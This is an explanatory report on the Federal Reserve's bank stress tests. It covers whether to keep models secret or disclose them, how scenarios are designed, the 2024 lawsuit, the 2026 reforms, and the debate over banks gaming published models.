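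The supervisor starts by committing to a pass mark and to a rule about what it will disclose. The bank then learns ω, the supervisor learns s, and the supervisor discloses whatever its rule requires. The bank chooses an asset, and the supervisor runs the test. The safe asset always passes, while the risky one passes only if s reaches the pass mark. A bank that fails must replace the risky asset with the safe one and also bears a cost, c, such as a fall in its share price. Measured against the safe asset, the payoffs are:

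| Bank's choice | Test result | Bank's payoff | Society's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe asset | Pass | 0 | 0 |
| Risky asset | Pass | u(ω) | v(ω) |
| Risky asset | Fail | −c | 0 |

Both u and v rise with ω. The bank always gains from a risky asset that passes, so u is never negative. Society gains only if ω is high enough, because a weak bank can harm others in a crisis. If p is the bank's estimate of its chance of passing, it buys the risky asset when

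p × u(ω) − (1 − p) × c ≥ 0.

If the supervisor discloses s, the bank knows whether it will pass, so p is either 1 or 0. It buys every asset that will pass, including those it knows would do badly in a crisis. In Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020), a summary for general readers, Leitner and Williams compare a favourable estimate to a "green light". If the supervisor keeps s secret, p depends on ω, because better assets are more likely to pass. The bank then acts on its own knowledge of the risky asset and buys it only when ω is above a threshold. The threshold rises with the pass mark and c, and may be so high that the bank turns down assets that would benefit society.

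An example adapted from one of theirs shows how much the cost of failing matters. Suppose an asset's crisis value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 cents, and society's gain is that value minus 50 cents. The supervisor's estimate of the crisis value also runs from 0 to 100, and the pass mark is 50. An asset's chance of passing rises evenly from 25% if its crisis value is 0 to 75% if it is 100. The bank gains the same amount from any risky asset that passes. The last column averages society's gain over all the assets on offer, including those the bank turns down.

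| Disclosure | Pass mark | Cost of failing, as a multiple of the gain from passing | Lowest value the bank will buy | Society's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 50 | Any | 0 cents | 4.2 cents |
| None | 50 | 0.5 | 17 cents | 6.2 cents |
| None | 50 | 1 | 50 cents | 8.3 cents |
| None | 50 | 2 | 83 cents | 4.9 cents |
| None | 50 | 3 | Buys nothing | 0 |
| None | 25 | 3 | 50 cents | 10.9 cents |

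When the pass mark is 50, secrecy does better than disclosure until the bank becomes so cautious that it rejects assets worth up to 87 cents.

### An easier test instead of disclosure

The last row of the table illustrates Leitner and Williams's main result, that full secrecy is always better than full disclosure if the supervisor can choose the pass mark freely. When secrecy makes a bank too cautious, the supervisor can lower the pass mark until the bank is willing to buy good assets again. The lower mark would also let more bad assets pass, but the bank no longer buys those. Good assets pass more often, and the best asset's chance of passing rises from 75% to 94%. With full disclosure, no pass mark gives society more than 4.2 cents.

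This result assumes that the bank knows more than the supervisor about the asset and wants more risk than society does. It also assumes that higher estimates are more likely for better assets, and that the worst estimates are bad enough that the supervisor would want to fail some banks. Leitner and Williams show that secrecy still beats full disclosure if the supervisor doesn't commit to its pass mark in advance and instead decides whether to pass the bank after seeing what it bought.

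*The Gatekeeping Expert's Dilemma* (2025) assumes that the supervisor, rather than the bank, knows the right level of risk for the bank. Secrecy then has a further drawback, because a bank that doesn't understand which scenarios worry the supervisor may be unprepared for them. Both assumptions are plausible for different risks. A bank usually knows more about its own borrowers, while a supervisor that sees every large bank's data may know more about the risks those banks share.

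The least realistic assumption is probably that the supervisor can choose the pass mark freely. The Fed applies the same formula to every tested bank, although some have much more to lose from a bad result. A mark low enough to reassure a cautious bank may let a reckless one take too much risk. Leitner and Williams show that full disclosure can be better than secrecy if banks differ enough, but their proof also requires a fairly accurate model. Disclosure must achieve more than half of what the supervisor would gain by replacing a useless model with a perfect one.

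The model in the example isn't that accurate. Disclosing it gives society 4.2 cents, about a third of the 12.5 cents a perfect model would give. Suppose half the banks lose nothing from failing, and the other half, the cautious banks, lose three times as much from failing as they gain from passing. A secret test with a pass mark of 25 still gives society an average of 7.0 cents, well above the figure for disclosure. But if the law fixes the mark at 50, secrecy gives only 2.1 cents, because the cautious banks buy nothing.

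### When some disclosure is still best

A supervisor can also disclose part of its model's results. In the simplest version, it announces only whether the estimate for an asset is above or below a cutoff.

Partial disclosure can lead an overcautious bank to invest. The bank in the earlier example buys nothing because it would lose three times as much by failing as it would gain by passing. Suppose the pass mark stays at 50, but the supervisor promises to warn the bank whenever the supervisor's estimate is below 33. If no warning comes, a 50-cent asset has a 75% chance of passing instead of 50%, which is just enough for the bank to buy it. Society's average gain rises from zero to 8.3 cents.

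If the supervisor can also choose the pass mark, it doesn't need disclosure to make banks bolder, because an easier test does that better. Disclosure may instead help restrain a bank that takes too much risk because failing costs it little. Suppose the cost of failing is only a fifth of the gain from passing. The best fully secret test has a pass mark of about 68. It discourages some bad purchases but also rejects many good assets, and society gains 4.5 cents. Society gains 5.3 cents if the supervisor sets the pass mark at 50 and makes an announcement whenever the estimate is above 60. Without an announcement, the bank concludes that it may well fail and buys only assets worth at least 50 cents, but after an announcement it buys anything.

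So some disclosure may be best even when the supervisor can choose any pass mark, and Leitner and Williams find this more likely when banks have a strong appetite for risk or when falling short of capital costs them little. Publishing the model also doesn't always call for a higher pass mark, which qualifies a common argument about capital. Tarullo suggested in 2017 that the Fed would have to raise minimum capital requirements materially if it published its models. In the example where failing costs the bank little, the best pass mark is about 68 under secrecy and 50 under full disclosure. In other cases, such as the bank with a high cost of failing, publication calls for a higher mark.

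A single cutoff is the best rule if the supervisor has to group its estimates into ranges, such as "high" and "low". Without that restriction, the best rule may be what Leitner and Williams call single-peaked. The supervisor makes the bank most cautious about assets with estimates close to the pass mark, and less cautious about those with much higher or lower estimates. It gives the same encouraging message for some very good and some very bad estimates, so the bank can't be certain that it will pass. A public agency seems unlikely to adopt this rule, because it would have to encourage banks to buy assets that its own model rates among the worst.

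Even the simple cutoff rule requires banks to trust the supervisor to follow it. Once the supervisor has seen a high estimate, it would rather not announce it, because the bank will be more careful without the announcement. If banks expect the supervisor to withhold high estimates, they learn nothing from its silence. Fixed rules and annual repetition make a promise to announce high estimates easier to keep, but a supervisor that can't make that promise may have to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing.

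*Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026), which considers secret decision rules in general, recommends publishing, as far as possible, only the parts of a rule that people cannot game. A supervisor could, for example, publish how well its model predicted past losses but not the coefficients. The paper also recommends making organisations justify any claim that they need secrecy, since they may have their own reasons for avoiding scrutiny.

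Since 2019 the Fed has published the losses its models project on hypothetical loan portfolios. Leitner and Williams argue that even this partial disclosure might lead many banks to copy those portfolios, because banks can predict how the test will treat them. Dogra and Rhee (2017) similarly conclude that banks that fear being wrongly classified as risky choose portfolios the supervisor considers safe, which leaves the banking system less diversified.

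### What different scenarios can teach

Leitner and Williams take the scenario as given and ask what the supervisor should reveal about its model. Parlatore and Philippon (2025), in *Designing Stress Scenarios*, ask which scenario a supervisor should choose if it doesn't know what risks banks have taken. In their account, the supervisor describes a scenario, each bank reports what it would lose, and the supervisor uses the answers to estimate the bank's exposure to each risk.

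Suppose two banks are exposed to unemployment and to interest rates. (The figures are invented, in billions of dollars.)

| | Bank X | Bank Y |
|---|---|---|
| Loss per point of extra unemployment | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Loss per point rise in interest rates | 0 | 2.0 |
| Loss if unemployment rises 5 points and rates fall 2 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Loss if unemployment rises 10 points and rates fall 4 | 16.0 | 16.0 |
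| Loss if unemployment rises 2 points and rates rise 3 | 3.2 | 10.8 |

In the first recession the banks look identical, because Bank Y's gain from falling interest rates offsets its larger loan losses. Doubling the severity doubles both banks' losses, so they still look identical. They look different only in the scenario with rising rates. The Fed's two scenarios in 2014 differed mainly in severity, so they were closer to the first recession and its doubled version.

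Severe scenarios have another disadvantage. Banks have little experience of extreme conditions, so their answers become less reliable. Parlatore and Philippon (2019), an earlier version, write a bank's reported loss as

reported loss = exposure 1 × shock 1 + exposure 2 × shock 2 + … + error,

where the variance of the error grows faster than the square of the shocks. A larger shock makes the exposure easier to see at first, but beyond some point the error grows faster than the useful part of the answer. With their baseline numbers and a single risk, a shock of 1.3 standard deviations reduces the variance of the supervisor's estimate of the exposure by 35%. A shock of four standard deviations reduces it by only 20%.

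With only one scenario, the supervisor has to decide which risks to stress. Parlatore and Philippon find that it should give more weight to risks that many banks are likely to share, because each bank's results then also provide information about the others. If a bank's exposures to two risks are unrelated, stressing one more heavily leaves the supervisor knowing less about the other. By their reasoning, a supervisor that tested only for recessions with falling rates would have learned little about banks' exposure to rising rates.

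None of this proves that more scenarios are always better. Each one takes work, and in Parlatore and Philippon's (2020) theory, banks answer less precisely when they have more scenarios to analyse. In their worked results, they assume that a second scenario would be too burdensome. They also assume that banks answer honestly and that banks' exposures don't depend on the test, though they list the strategic choice of exposures as a subject for future work. Still, varied scenarios would probably make gaming harder even if banks knew all of them, because a hedge that pays out only when share prices collapse does little to help a bank pass a scenario in which they don't.

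The benefit depends on how supervisors use the answers. In the final version of their study, Parlatore and Philippon calculate that the information is more valuable for targeted measures, such as making one bank reduce one exposure, than for broad capital requirements. The stress capital buffer is a broad requirement, so the Fed would gain less from extra scenarios if it used them only to set the buffer.

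More practical work also favours a few well-chosen scenarios. In *Designing Market Shock Scenarios*, Abdymomunov, Duan and colleagues (2024) warn that a single scenario can miss a bank's weaknesses, and propose a way to cover most of the risk to trading positions with a few scenarios. The Systemic Risk Centre (2026) recommends several, calling one "simply not enough".

### Publishing the results is a separate decision

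A supervisor can publish each bank's results and keep the model secret, or do the reverse. Publishing the model before the test changes what banks choose to hold, while publishing the results afterwards mainly affects how investors and other banks treat a tested bank.

The main theoretical objection to publishing results is that it can stop banks from insuring each other. Suppose one of ten banks is going to lose $10 billion, nobody knows which, and each can afford to lose $5 billion. If they agree to share the loss, each pays $1 billion and all ten survive. If a supervisor first publishes results that identify the bank, the other nine have no reason to join, and that bank fails. Economists call this the Hirshleifer effect. *Stress tests and information disclosure* (Goldstein and Leitner, 2018) shows that disclosure can destroy risk-sharing in this way, but also that some disclosure may be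 necessary for risk-sharing to happen. For example, if outsiders think the average bank is too weak to deal with, no bank can find a partner until the supervisor identifies some of the sound ones.

Goldstein and Sapra (2013) review this and other objections in *Should Banks' Stress Test Results be Disclosed?* Investors may overreact to the results, and banks may make worse decisions to look good. Traders may also do less research of their own, which would leave supervisors with less to learn from market prices. Goldstein and Sapra still favour publishing the results because they think it makes the financial system more stable.

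But according to Chicago Booth's *Bank stress tests*, they want the Fed to keep its models secret so that banks don't "study to the test". They also want it to publish each bank's exposures by type of asset, country and maturity, so that investors can judge whether the bank gamed the test. This combination is harder to maintain when the test repeats, because banks learn a little more about the model from each set of published results.

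### Quantities the theory takes as given

Whether secrecy does more good than harm depends on three quantities that the theory does not provide: how wrong the model is, how quickly banks can change what they hold, and how much good lending they give up out of caution.

Errors matter most when the model treats assets with different losses as the same. If the two loan types lost 4.9% and 5.3% instead of 4% and 8%, the model's 5% would still be right for the original mix, but moving $75 billion into type B would add only $0.3 billion to true losses instead of $3 billion. A better model doesn't always strengthen the case for disclosure. In one calculation with a fixed pass mark, Leitner and Williams replace a growing share of the model's estimates with random numbers, and secrecy is better when that share is between 7% and 66%. Disclosure is better below that range because a very accurate model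 leaves little to game, and above it because even good assets are likely to fail, so secrecy discourages banks from buying them.

In Leitner and Williams's model, the bank chooses its assets once and can change all of them. If the bank in the two-loan example could move only $10 billion a year, the hidden shortfall would grow by $0.4 billion a year. A supervisor that noticed the difference between the loan types and corrected its model after two years would limit the shortfall to $0.8 billion. Banks can change derivatives faster, and the largest already cut theirs every December to reduce their surcharge. Shapiro and Zeng (2023), in *Stress testing and bank lending*, argue that repetition also affects how strict a test is. Banks use each test to judge how strict the next will be, so a supervisor may make one test softer to encourage lending or tougher to discourage risk.

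Over-caution is the hardest of the three to measure, because nobody records the good loans that banks decide not to make. Leitner and Williams cite a 2016 study by Gissler, Oldfather and Ruffino, which found evidence that uncertainty about new mortgage rules led banks to lend less. But those banks were unsure what the rules would be, rather than how a secret model would treat a loan. A closer test would compare types of loan before and after the Fed began to disclose more in 2019. If secrecy had been holding back good loans, lending should have grown most in the types the Fed disclosed most about, without higher losses later. The pandemic, which began a year after the change, would make that comparison difficult.

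## How did the Federal Reserve come to publish its models and scenarios?

The Fed disclosed its stress test methods in stages. In 2013 it explained how it would design the hypothetical recession, in 2019 it described its models more fully, and in October 2025 it published the models themselves. It did so under threat of a lawsuit, and the September 2026 rules made publication annual.

### Early disclosures

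The 2013 scenario policy statement gave banks their first written guide to future tests. It set a 10% floor on peak unemployment and called for a rise of three to five percentage points, so with unemployment at 7%, a bank could expect a peak between 10% and 12%. The statement was much vaguer about most other variables, so a bank could guess the kind of recession but not how it would affect a particular portfolio.

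In February 2019 the Federal Reserve (2019) adopted a statement of its modelling principles, which include simplicity, stability and independence from the banks' own models. In a separate notice, the Federal Reserve (2019) promised to describe the models more fully and to publish projected loss rates for groups of similar loans and for portfolios of hypothetical loans.

These disclosures told banks how large a loss the Fed projected on a typical portfolio, but not always why. Suppose the Fed projects a loss of 12% on a hypothetical set of credit card loans and 20% on a riskier set, whose borrowers have lower credit scores and use more of their credit limits. A bank can see that the two features together add eight percentage points, but not how much each one adds. If the Fed publishes the equation and its coefficients, the bank may learn that credit scores account for two points and the use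 of credit limits for six, and therefore which borrowers to look for.

The formula for the stress capital buffer, introduced in 2020, let a bank calculate how much a better stress test result would lower its capital requirement, though it revealed nothing new about the Federal Reserve's models.

### A promise and a lawsuit

On 23 December 2024 the Fed announced that it would seek public comment on its models and on each year's scenarios, and that it would average results over two years. It said administrative law had changed a great deal in recent years. When the Federal Reserve (2025) published the models ten months later, Michelle Bowman, now its vice chair for supervision, said more bluntly that the Fed had made the promise "in an effort to avoid litigation".

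The day after the Fed made this promise, the Bank Policy Institute and the American Bankers Association, which both represent banks, sued it in a federal court in Ohio, together with the US Chamber of Commerce and two Ohio business groups. They relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, the main law on federal rulemaking, which generally requires an agency to publish a proposed rule and consider public comments before adopting it. The groups argued that the models and scenarios in effect set binding capital requirements, so the Fed should have put them through this process. They did not ask the court to abolish stress tests.

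The associations have since obtained much of what they sued for. The two banking groups welcomed the final rules in a joint statement, according to 鲍's *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. It is unclear whether they have dropped the case.

### The proposals of 2025

In April 2025 the Fed proposed the two-year average. It also proposed that new buffers take effect on 1 January instead of 1 October, to give banks more time to adjust.

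The Federal Reserve originally planned to start averaging immediately. When it announced buffers in August 2025, it said that it would average that year's results with those of 2024 if it adopted the rule as proposed (Federal Reserve, 2025). Averaging would have raised Goldman Sachs's buffer by about 1.5 percentage points, assuming unchanged dividends, because the bank's projected fall in capital averaged about 4.2 points over the two tests, against 2.7 points in 2025 alone.

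The October 2025 proposal was much broader. The Fed published its models with full documentation and asked for comments on them. It also published its proposed 2026 scenarios and the models that generate them. Until then, banks had seen each scenario only in its final form.

The Fed also proposed to make future scenarios easier to anticipate. The Federal Reserve staff memo describes new guides for seven scenario variables, in addition to the existing guides for unemployment and house prices. With these, banks would have a published starting point for much more of the scenario.

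The proposal also set out how the Fed would change its models in later years. According to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Reserve Capital Stress Testing* (2025), the Fed would publish its model documentation by 15 May each year and take comments on any material change before using it. A change would be material if it moved any bank's projected CET1 ratio by at least 0.2 percentage points, or the average across banks by at least 0.1. For the invented bank, 0.2 points is $2 billion. The Fed could make smaller changes without taking comments first, which would leave it some room to correct its models quickly.

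### Why the measurement date had to move

To take comments on a scenario, the Fed has to publish a draft months before the test. A bank that sees the draft before its balance sheet is measured can rearrange the balance sheet to suit the scenario. The Fed therefore proposed to move the measurement date, known as the jump-off date, from 31 December to 30 September, so that it would already have passed if the draft were published in October.

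The 2026 test did not have this protection. The Fed published the draft scenario on 24 October 2025, and the test started from banks' balance sheets on 31 December, so banks had 68 days to adjust them. The draft was also a good guide to the final scenarios, which the Fed described in February as "substantially similar" to it.

The 2026 results did not affect any bank's capital requirement, but banks couldn't have been sure of that in December, because the Fed did not vote to freeze the buffers until February. The last quarter of 2025 would therefore be a good period to look for window dressing. Researchers could check whether tested banks cut the loans and securities that did worst in the draft scenario, and whether they bought them back in early 2026. Finding no such changes would be weaker evidence, since some banks may have expected the Fed to delay new requirements while it reviewed its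 models.

### The first round of comments

The public had until 1 December 2025 to comment on the 2026 scenarios and, after an extension, until 21 February 2026 to comment on the rest of the proposal. The Fed finalised the scenarios on 4 February 2026 and responded to comments on them in its *2026 Scenario Review of Comments*.

The final scenarios differed little from the drafts. Some revisions made the test milder. According to the Federal Reserve staff memo, the final version reduced the shocks to certain securities and commodities. The Fed said it wanted to treat similar positions more consistently and make the shocks more plausible. One round is too little to show whether comments will generally push the scenarios in the banks' favour, but researchers can now check by comparing the draft and final versions each year. The Federal Reserve's *Dodd-Frank Act Stress Tests 2026* page provides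 both for download, including the full and simplified sets of market shocks.

On the same day, the Fed froze the buffers until 2027. Bowman said this would let the Fed correct any deficiencies in its models that the comments revealed.

### A test with no effect on requirements

The Fed tested 32 banks in June 2026 and projected $708 billion of losses (Wolak, 2026, *Fed annual stress test finds banks resilient in severe recession scenario*). The $718 billion given earlier is larger because it counts provisions, which include money that banks set aside for later losses. Every bank stayed above its minimum capital requirements. The banks' combined fall in capital was the smallest since the Fed reformed the test in 2020 (Campbell, 2026, *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*).

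The freeze helped some banks and hurt others. Goldman's capital ratio fell by 0.2 points more than in 2025, so without the freeze, and with unchanged dividends, its buffer would have risen by the same amount. Citizens and KeyCorp did better than in their previous test, in 2024, but had to wait for any benefit.

鲍 reports that, even with a frozen buffer, large banks paid out more capital through dividends and share buybacks after the results than in 2019, the previous record year.

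### The final rules

The Fed adopted two final rules on 30 September 2026, with only Barr voting against them. 鲍 reports that they largely follow the 2025 proposals. But according to *Fed's Bowman previews new twists in stress test reforms* (Campbell, 2026), public comments led to two new provisions, which Bowman described in a speech on 18 September.

According to the Fed's announcement, as reported by the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı in *Fed, bankaların stres testine yönelik değişiklikleri tamamladı* (2026), the first rule requires the Fed to take public comment every year on its scenarios and on material changes to its models. The rule also updates the scenario framework, settles which models the Fed will use in 2027 and changes the test's calendar. Since the rules stay close to the proposals, the new calendar probably includes the 30 September jump-off date.

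Under the same rule, banks with large trading books will face two global market shocks each year, and the one that causes a bank the larger loss will count towards its result. The 2026 test had only one, which applied to Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase and other large trading banks.

Adding a second shock to the test makes a narrow hedge less useful. Suppose a bank would lose $5 billion if share prices collapsed and interest rates fell, and $4 billion if interest rates jumped. It buys a hedge that pays $3 billion in the first case and nothing in the second. If the test includes only the first shock, the hedge cuts the bank's loss from $5 billion to $2 billion. If the test includes both shocks and counts the larger loss, the hedge cuts it only to $4 billion. To reduce it further, the bank has to hedge against rising rates too, which costs more but also covers more of its real risk. But if the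 second shock were a slightly milder version of the first, the same hedge would work in both.

The second rule introduces the two-year average, but only from 2028. That year's average will combine the 2027 and 2028 tests, so every model used in them will have been open to public comment. The delay also means no bank will have to average in its result from 2024, when projected falls in capital were much larger.

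At the same time, the Fed began a new consultation on its model of non-interest income (fees and similar revenue). It wants the model to reflect differences in how banks earn this income. The public has 60 days to comment after the notice is published in the Federal Register.

### What averaging does to a buffer

The Fed expects the reforms as a whole to reduce the yearly changes in capital requirements by about half, without a material effect on their overall level. Averaging alone could achieve that. Call a bank's projected fall in capital x₁ in the first year, x₂ in the second and x₃ in the third. Without averaging, the buffer in the third year changes by x₃ − x₂, assuming constant dividends and ignoring the floor. With averaging, it changes by

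(x₃ + x₂) ÷ 2 − (x₂ + x₁) ÷ 2 = (x₃ − x₁) ÷ 2.

If the results vary randomly around a steady level, x₃ is typically as far from x₁ as it is from x₂, so dividing x₃ − x₁ by two cuts the typical change in half. The Fed can therefore meet its target even if its models and scenarios remain as volatile as before.

Only banks tested in both years will get an average. If the Fed keeps testing smaller banks every other year, their buffers will still depend on a single result.

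Averaging also slows the response to a lasting change in risk. Suppose the invented bank's projected fall is 2.8 points for two years and then rises to 4.0 points and stays there. Its dividends are 0.4% of risk-weighted assets throughout.

| Year | Projected fall | Buffer from the latest test | Buffer from the two-year average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 points | 3.2% | |
| 2 | 2.8 points | 3.2% | 3.2% |
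| 3 | 4.0 points | 4.4% | 3.8% |
| 4 | 4.0 points | 4.4% | 4.4% |

In the third year, the bank needs $6 billion less capital than it would without averaging, just after the test showed it to be riskier. The Levy Economics Institute objects to averaging for this reason. It accepts that averaging is slightly stricter when projected falls are shrinking, as they have been since 2024, but warns that averaging will delay the increase in required capital once tests begin to pick up the risks of high interest rates.

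The average also makes buffers easier to predict, because a bank will know half of its next result a year ahead. It doesn't much change the total reward for gaming. If a bank lowers its projected fall by half a point in one test, its buffer drops by a quarter of a point for two years instead of half a point for one, as long as the buffer stays above the floor.

### What banks still can't see

Bowman said the Fed would publish details it had previously kept secret, including equations and variables, according to 中财网's *美联储优化银行压力测试 结果更透明可预测* (2026), a brief Chinese news report of the September speech. Once a bank knows the scenario, it can put its own data into those equations and estimate its result. It can't do the same for its competitors, because the detailed loan data that banks send to the Fed are confidential. Outside researchers also lack these data, so they can examine the models but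 can't fully reproduce the results.

Some of what the Fed learns from the test will also stay private. Bowman said the Fed would use the results to alert a bank's supervisors to possible weaknesses, which they could then discuss with the bank. The buffer formula would not determine these warnings, so a bank that had calculated its score in advance might still not know what its supervisors would ask about.

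## Does publishing the models make the test better or easier to game?

Nobody has yet measured how much publishing the models improves the test or makes it easier to game. The Fed's estimate of how its new models would change capital requirements assumes that banks would hold the same loans and securities whether or not they could read the models. In the first round of public comments, outsiders found one error and one gap in the Fed's documentation. The Fed also softened three of its scenario assumptions.

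### The case for publication

Banks' trade groups rely mainly on the legal argument behind the 2024 lawsuit, that a binding capital requirement needs public comment. SIFMA (2026) and several other associations told the Fed that taking comments was critical to meeting its obligations under the Administrative Procedure Act. On this view, a bank should be able to see and dispute a coefficient that adds $5 billion to its requirement, even if publishing the models makes the test no more accurate.

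Bowman also said, in the Federal Reserve's February 2026 announcement, that public comments on the models should make them fairer and more effective. According to Hintze (2026), she expects stronger market discipline as well, meaning that investors would be better at telling risky banks from safe ones. Stephen Miran, another governor, thinks scrutiny will build trust and improve regulation over time, according to FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*. He also thought the draft scenario for 2026 looked implausible.

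The Fed's staff put more weight on planning. In *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability*, a memo to the governors, Aiken, Williams and colleagues (2025) argue that banks may lend more to households and businesses if they get fewer surprises in June, but they don't estimate how much more. The Bank Policy Institute and the American Bankers Association made similar claims when they welcomed the final rules, according to 鲍.

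### The case against

Barr has opposed the reforms at every stage. In *Statement on Stress Test Proposal* (Barr, 2025), he warned that banks would shift into assets whose risk the models understate, and that public comment would slow changes to the models. In October he expanded his list of objections to ten. He considers the Fed's earlier disclosures sufficient and compares full disclosure to handing out exam questions in advance.

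Publishing the models could lead the test to understate losses even if every comment from the banks were correct. Barr expects banks to complain about models that overstate their losses and to keep quiet about models that understate them. Suppose a bank's projection contains ten errors of $1 billion each, five in each direction, so that the total is right. The bank reports the five that overstate its losses, and the Fed confirms and corrects them. Each correction improves the model, but the bank's projected losses are now $5 billion too low. Barr calls this a "one-way ratchet".

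Publication is also hard to reverse. Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, argued that the Fed should have asked whether to disclose its models before disclosing them, because it can't withdraw the details without materially changing the models. The Fed could have published a single model first, such as its credit card model, and watched what banks did with it.

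鲍 reports that Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at the think tank Better Markets, considers the test increasingly hollow and wants the Fed to stop using it to set capital requirements. Tarullo had warned earlier that publication would call for higher minimum requirements, but the Fed has been moving in the opposite direction. In March, Barr (2026), in *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals*, opposed three further capital proposals, arguing that together with the stress test changes they would reduce banks' common equity.

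### What the Fed's estimates leave out

Aiken and colleagues say publication could lead to a model monoculture and could delay updates to the models while risks build up where the test is lenient. They don't estimate the size of either effect. Barr says the full proposal acknowledges that gaming will increase but doesn't estimate how much this will lower capital.

The staff did estimate the effect of the new models and the redesigned market shock. If the Fed had used them in the 2024 and 2025 tests, the banks' combined buffer would have been about 0.23 percentage points lower on average, a reduction equal to roughly 2.2% of the common equity they must hold. The staff call this negligible. For the invented bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, it comes to $2.3 billion. The reduction was 0.41 points in 2024 and 0.05 in 2025, so two years of results are limited evidence, although the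 staff say they found little effect across a wider range of conditions.

This calculation uses balance sheets that banks chose before they could see the models, so it measures the effect of changing the models but not the effect of publishing them.

Even limited gaming could matter as much. Barr's figures imply that the tested banks have about $11.5 trillion of risk-weighted assets, so 0.23 points is about $26 billion. In the 2026 test, 4% of projected losses was $29 billion. If banks found ways to remove that 4% without reducing their real risk, requirements could fall by about as much again. The fall would be smaller if some of those losses came after capital reached its low point or if banks were already at the buffer's floor. Macro hedges cut projected losses by billions of dollars at some banks well before the Fed published its models.

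Banks could also choose to hold less spare capital. The Fed expects the reforms to halve the yearly movements in buffers, which have averaged 0.65 percentage points, or 0.37 points at the largest banks. If banks kept just enough spare capital to cover a typical movement, they could release between 0.19 and 0.33 points, or $21 billion to $37 billion across the industry. The true figure may be lower, because banks hold spare capital for other reasons.

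Some of the extra lending the staff hope for would have to come from this same capital. Banks can lend more if they need a smaller cushion, but they would then enter a recession with less protection. They could also pay the money out to shareholders instead of lending more.

### Barr's $115 billion

In October 2025, Barr said that the new credit, market and operational risk models would have raised projected capital ratios by roughly 100 basis points, or one percentage point, in the 2024 or 2025 test. (A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point.) He put this at $115 billion of capital. The Fed replied that its new revenue models largely offset the change. Both claims agree with the staff's estimates of the combined fall in the banks' CET1 ratio, in percentage points of risk-weighted assets:

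| | 2024 test | 2025 test |
|---|---|---|
| Fall with the existing models | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Effect of new credit models | −0.4 | −0.5 |
| Effect of new market risk models | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Effect of new operational risk model | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| Effect of new securities models | 0.0 | +0.1 |
| Effect of new revenue models | +0.7 | +0.8 |
| Fall with the proposed models | 2.1 | 1.6 |

(The 2024 column doesn't add up exactly because of rounding.)

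The three groups of models that Barr singled out reduce the fall by 1.2 points in the first year and 1.0 in the second. The revenue models project lower income, which adds back 0.7 and 0.8 points. So $115 billion is the effect of only part of the package, and the net effect on requirements is closer to the $26 billion calculated above. In December 2025 the Fed also published the industry's combined results for the 2025 test under both sets of models, according to its *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability Proposals Q&As* (2025).

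Barr doubts that the offset will last. He says the revenue models will rely on the industry's own estimates of noninterest income and expenses, which gives banks a reason to make those estimates more optimistic. An offset of 0.7 points is worth about $80 billion, and the 2026 test projected $719 billion of revenue after expenses. If optimistic estimates raised that projection by about 11%, they would cancel the offset.

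European practice supports Barr on this point. In its 2023 test, the European Banking Authority replaced banks' own projections of fee income with top-down ones, while the Fed is considering relying more on the industry's estimates. The Fed hasn't settled its revenue models, since it began a new consultation on noninterest income in September 2026.

Some of the other model changes could make gaming easier. Aiken and colleagues want to reduce regional differences in projected losses on household loans, partly so that the test doesn't steer credit away from particular places. Suppose mortgages lose 4% in one region and 1% in another, but the model projects 2% for both. A bank that moves $10 billion of lending from the safer region to the riskier one adds $300 million to its true losses and nothing to its projected losses. Publishing the less detailed model lets every bank see this opportunity.

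### What the first comments changed

The Fed received five comments on its draft scenarios for 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Review of Comments and Summary of Changes* (2026) gives its response to each point. Leaving aside general complaints about severity and requests for explanation, commenters objected to 11 specific assumptions:

| Assumption | Fed's decision |
|---|---|
| Market shocks that seemed inconsistent with one another | Cut the rise in oil prices from 77% to 27.9% and softened other commodity shocks |
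| The same shock for two kinds of mortgage security | Cut the shock from 46.4 to 37.4 basis points |
| Default by a highly rated government | Excluded governments rated AA− or higher |
| Rise in the spread on BBB-rated corporate bonds | Kept |
| Fall in commercial property prices | Kept |
| Rise in mortgage spreads | Kept |
| Size and speed of the fall in share prices | Kept |
| Slow decline in share-price volatility after its peak | Kept |
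| Fall in company dividends | Kept |
| Shocks to low-rated corporate bonds | Kept |
| 90% loss if a bank's largest trading partner defaults | Put off until later |

All 11 objections favored a milder test, and the review records no request for a harsher number. The objections fit Barr's prediction about who would comment and what they would ask for, but the Fed turned down most of them and accepted three at least in part.

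The three changes are defensible. A commenter pointed out that banks can deliver many ordinary mortgage securities to settle a common type of forward contract, so the prices of the two should move together. The Fed agreed and gave those securities the contract's shock of 34.9 basis points. It lacked data on what share of the banks' securities qualified, so it assumed 90%, which gave a new average shock of 37.4 basis points. The size of the correction depends on that assumption. The new average implies a shock of about 60 basis points for the securities that didn't qualify, so if only 70% qualified, the average would be about 42 basis points.

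The Fed looked for a precedent on oil and found that prices rose just over 20% during the 2007–09 crisis, while corporate bond spreads widened about as much as in the market shock. The commenter wanted each bank to use its own ratings for government defaults. The Fed chose the median rating across banks, which stops a single optimistic bank from excluding a risky government.

New data made some other assumptions harsher. The assumed fall in share prices rose from 54% in the draft to 58% in the final version, and the assumed fall in house prices rose from 29% to 30%. The Fed says the softer commodity shocks did not materially change the severity of the test.

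Bowman's argument that outsiders would correct errors has some support too. One commenter noticed a wrong sign in a published equation, though the Fed's working model had the right one. Another tried to reproduce the scenario's fall in GDP and got about 4.1% instead of 4.8%, because the Fed had not published how it sets two of the model's inputs. It has now done so. These corrections make the scenario easier to check, but they did not change any of its numbers.

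The second global market shock in the final rules goes against the ratchet because, for a given first shock, it can only leave a bank's loss unchanged or increase it. The second shock isn't in the staff memo of October 2025, so the Fed seems to have added it after the proposal.

The comments will probably stay one-sided, because a bank gains nothing by asking for a harsher test. The Fed could offset this by paying outside researchers to look for places where its models understate losses. It could also keep a public count like the one above that covers the models as well as the scenarios.

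### Will the models become slow to change?

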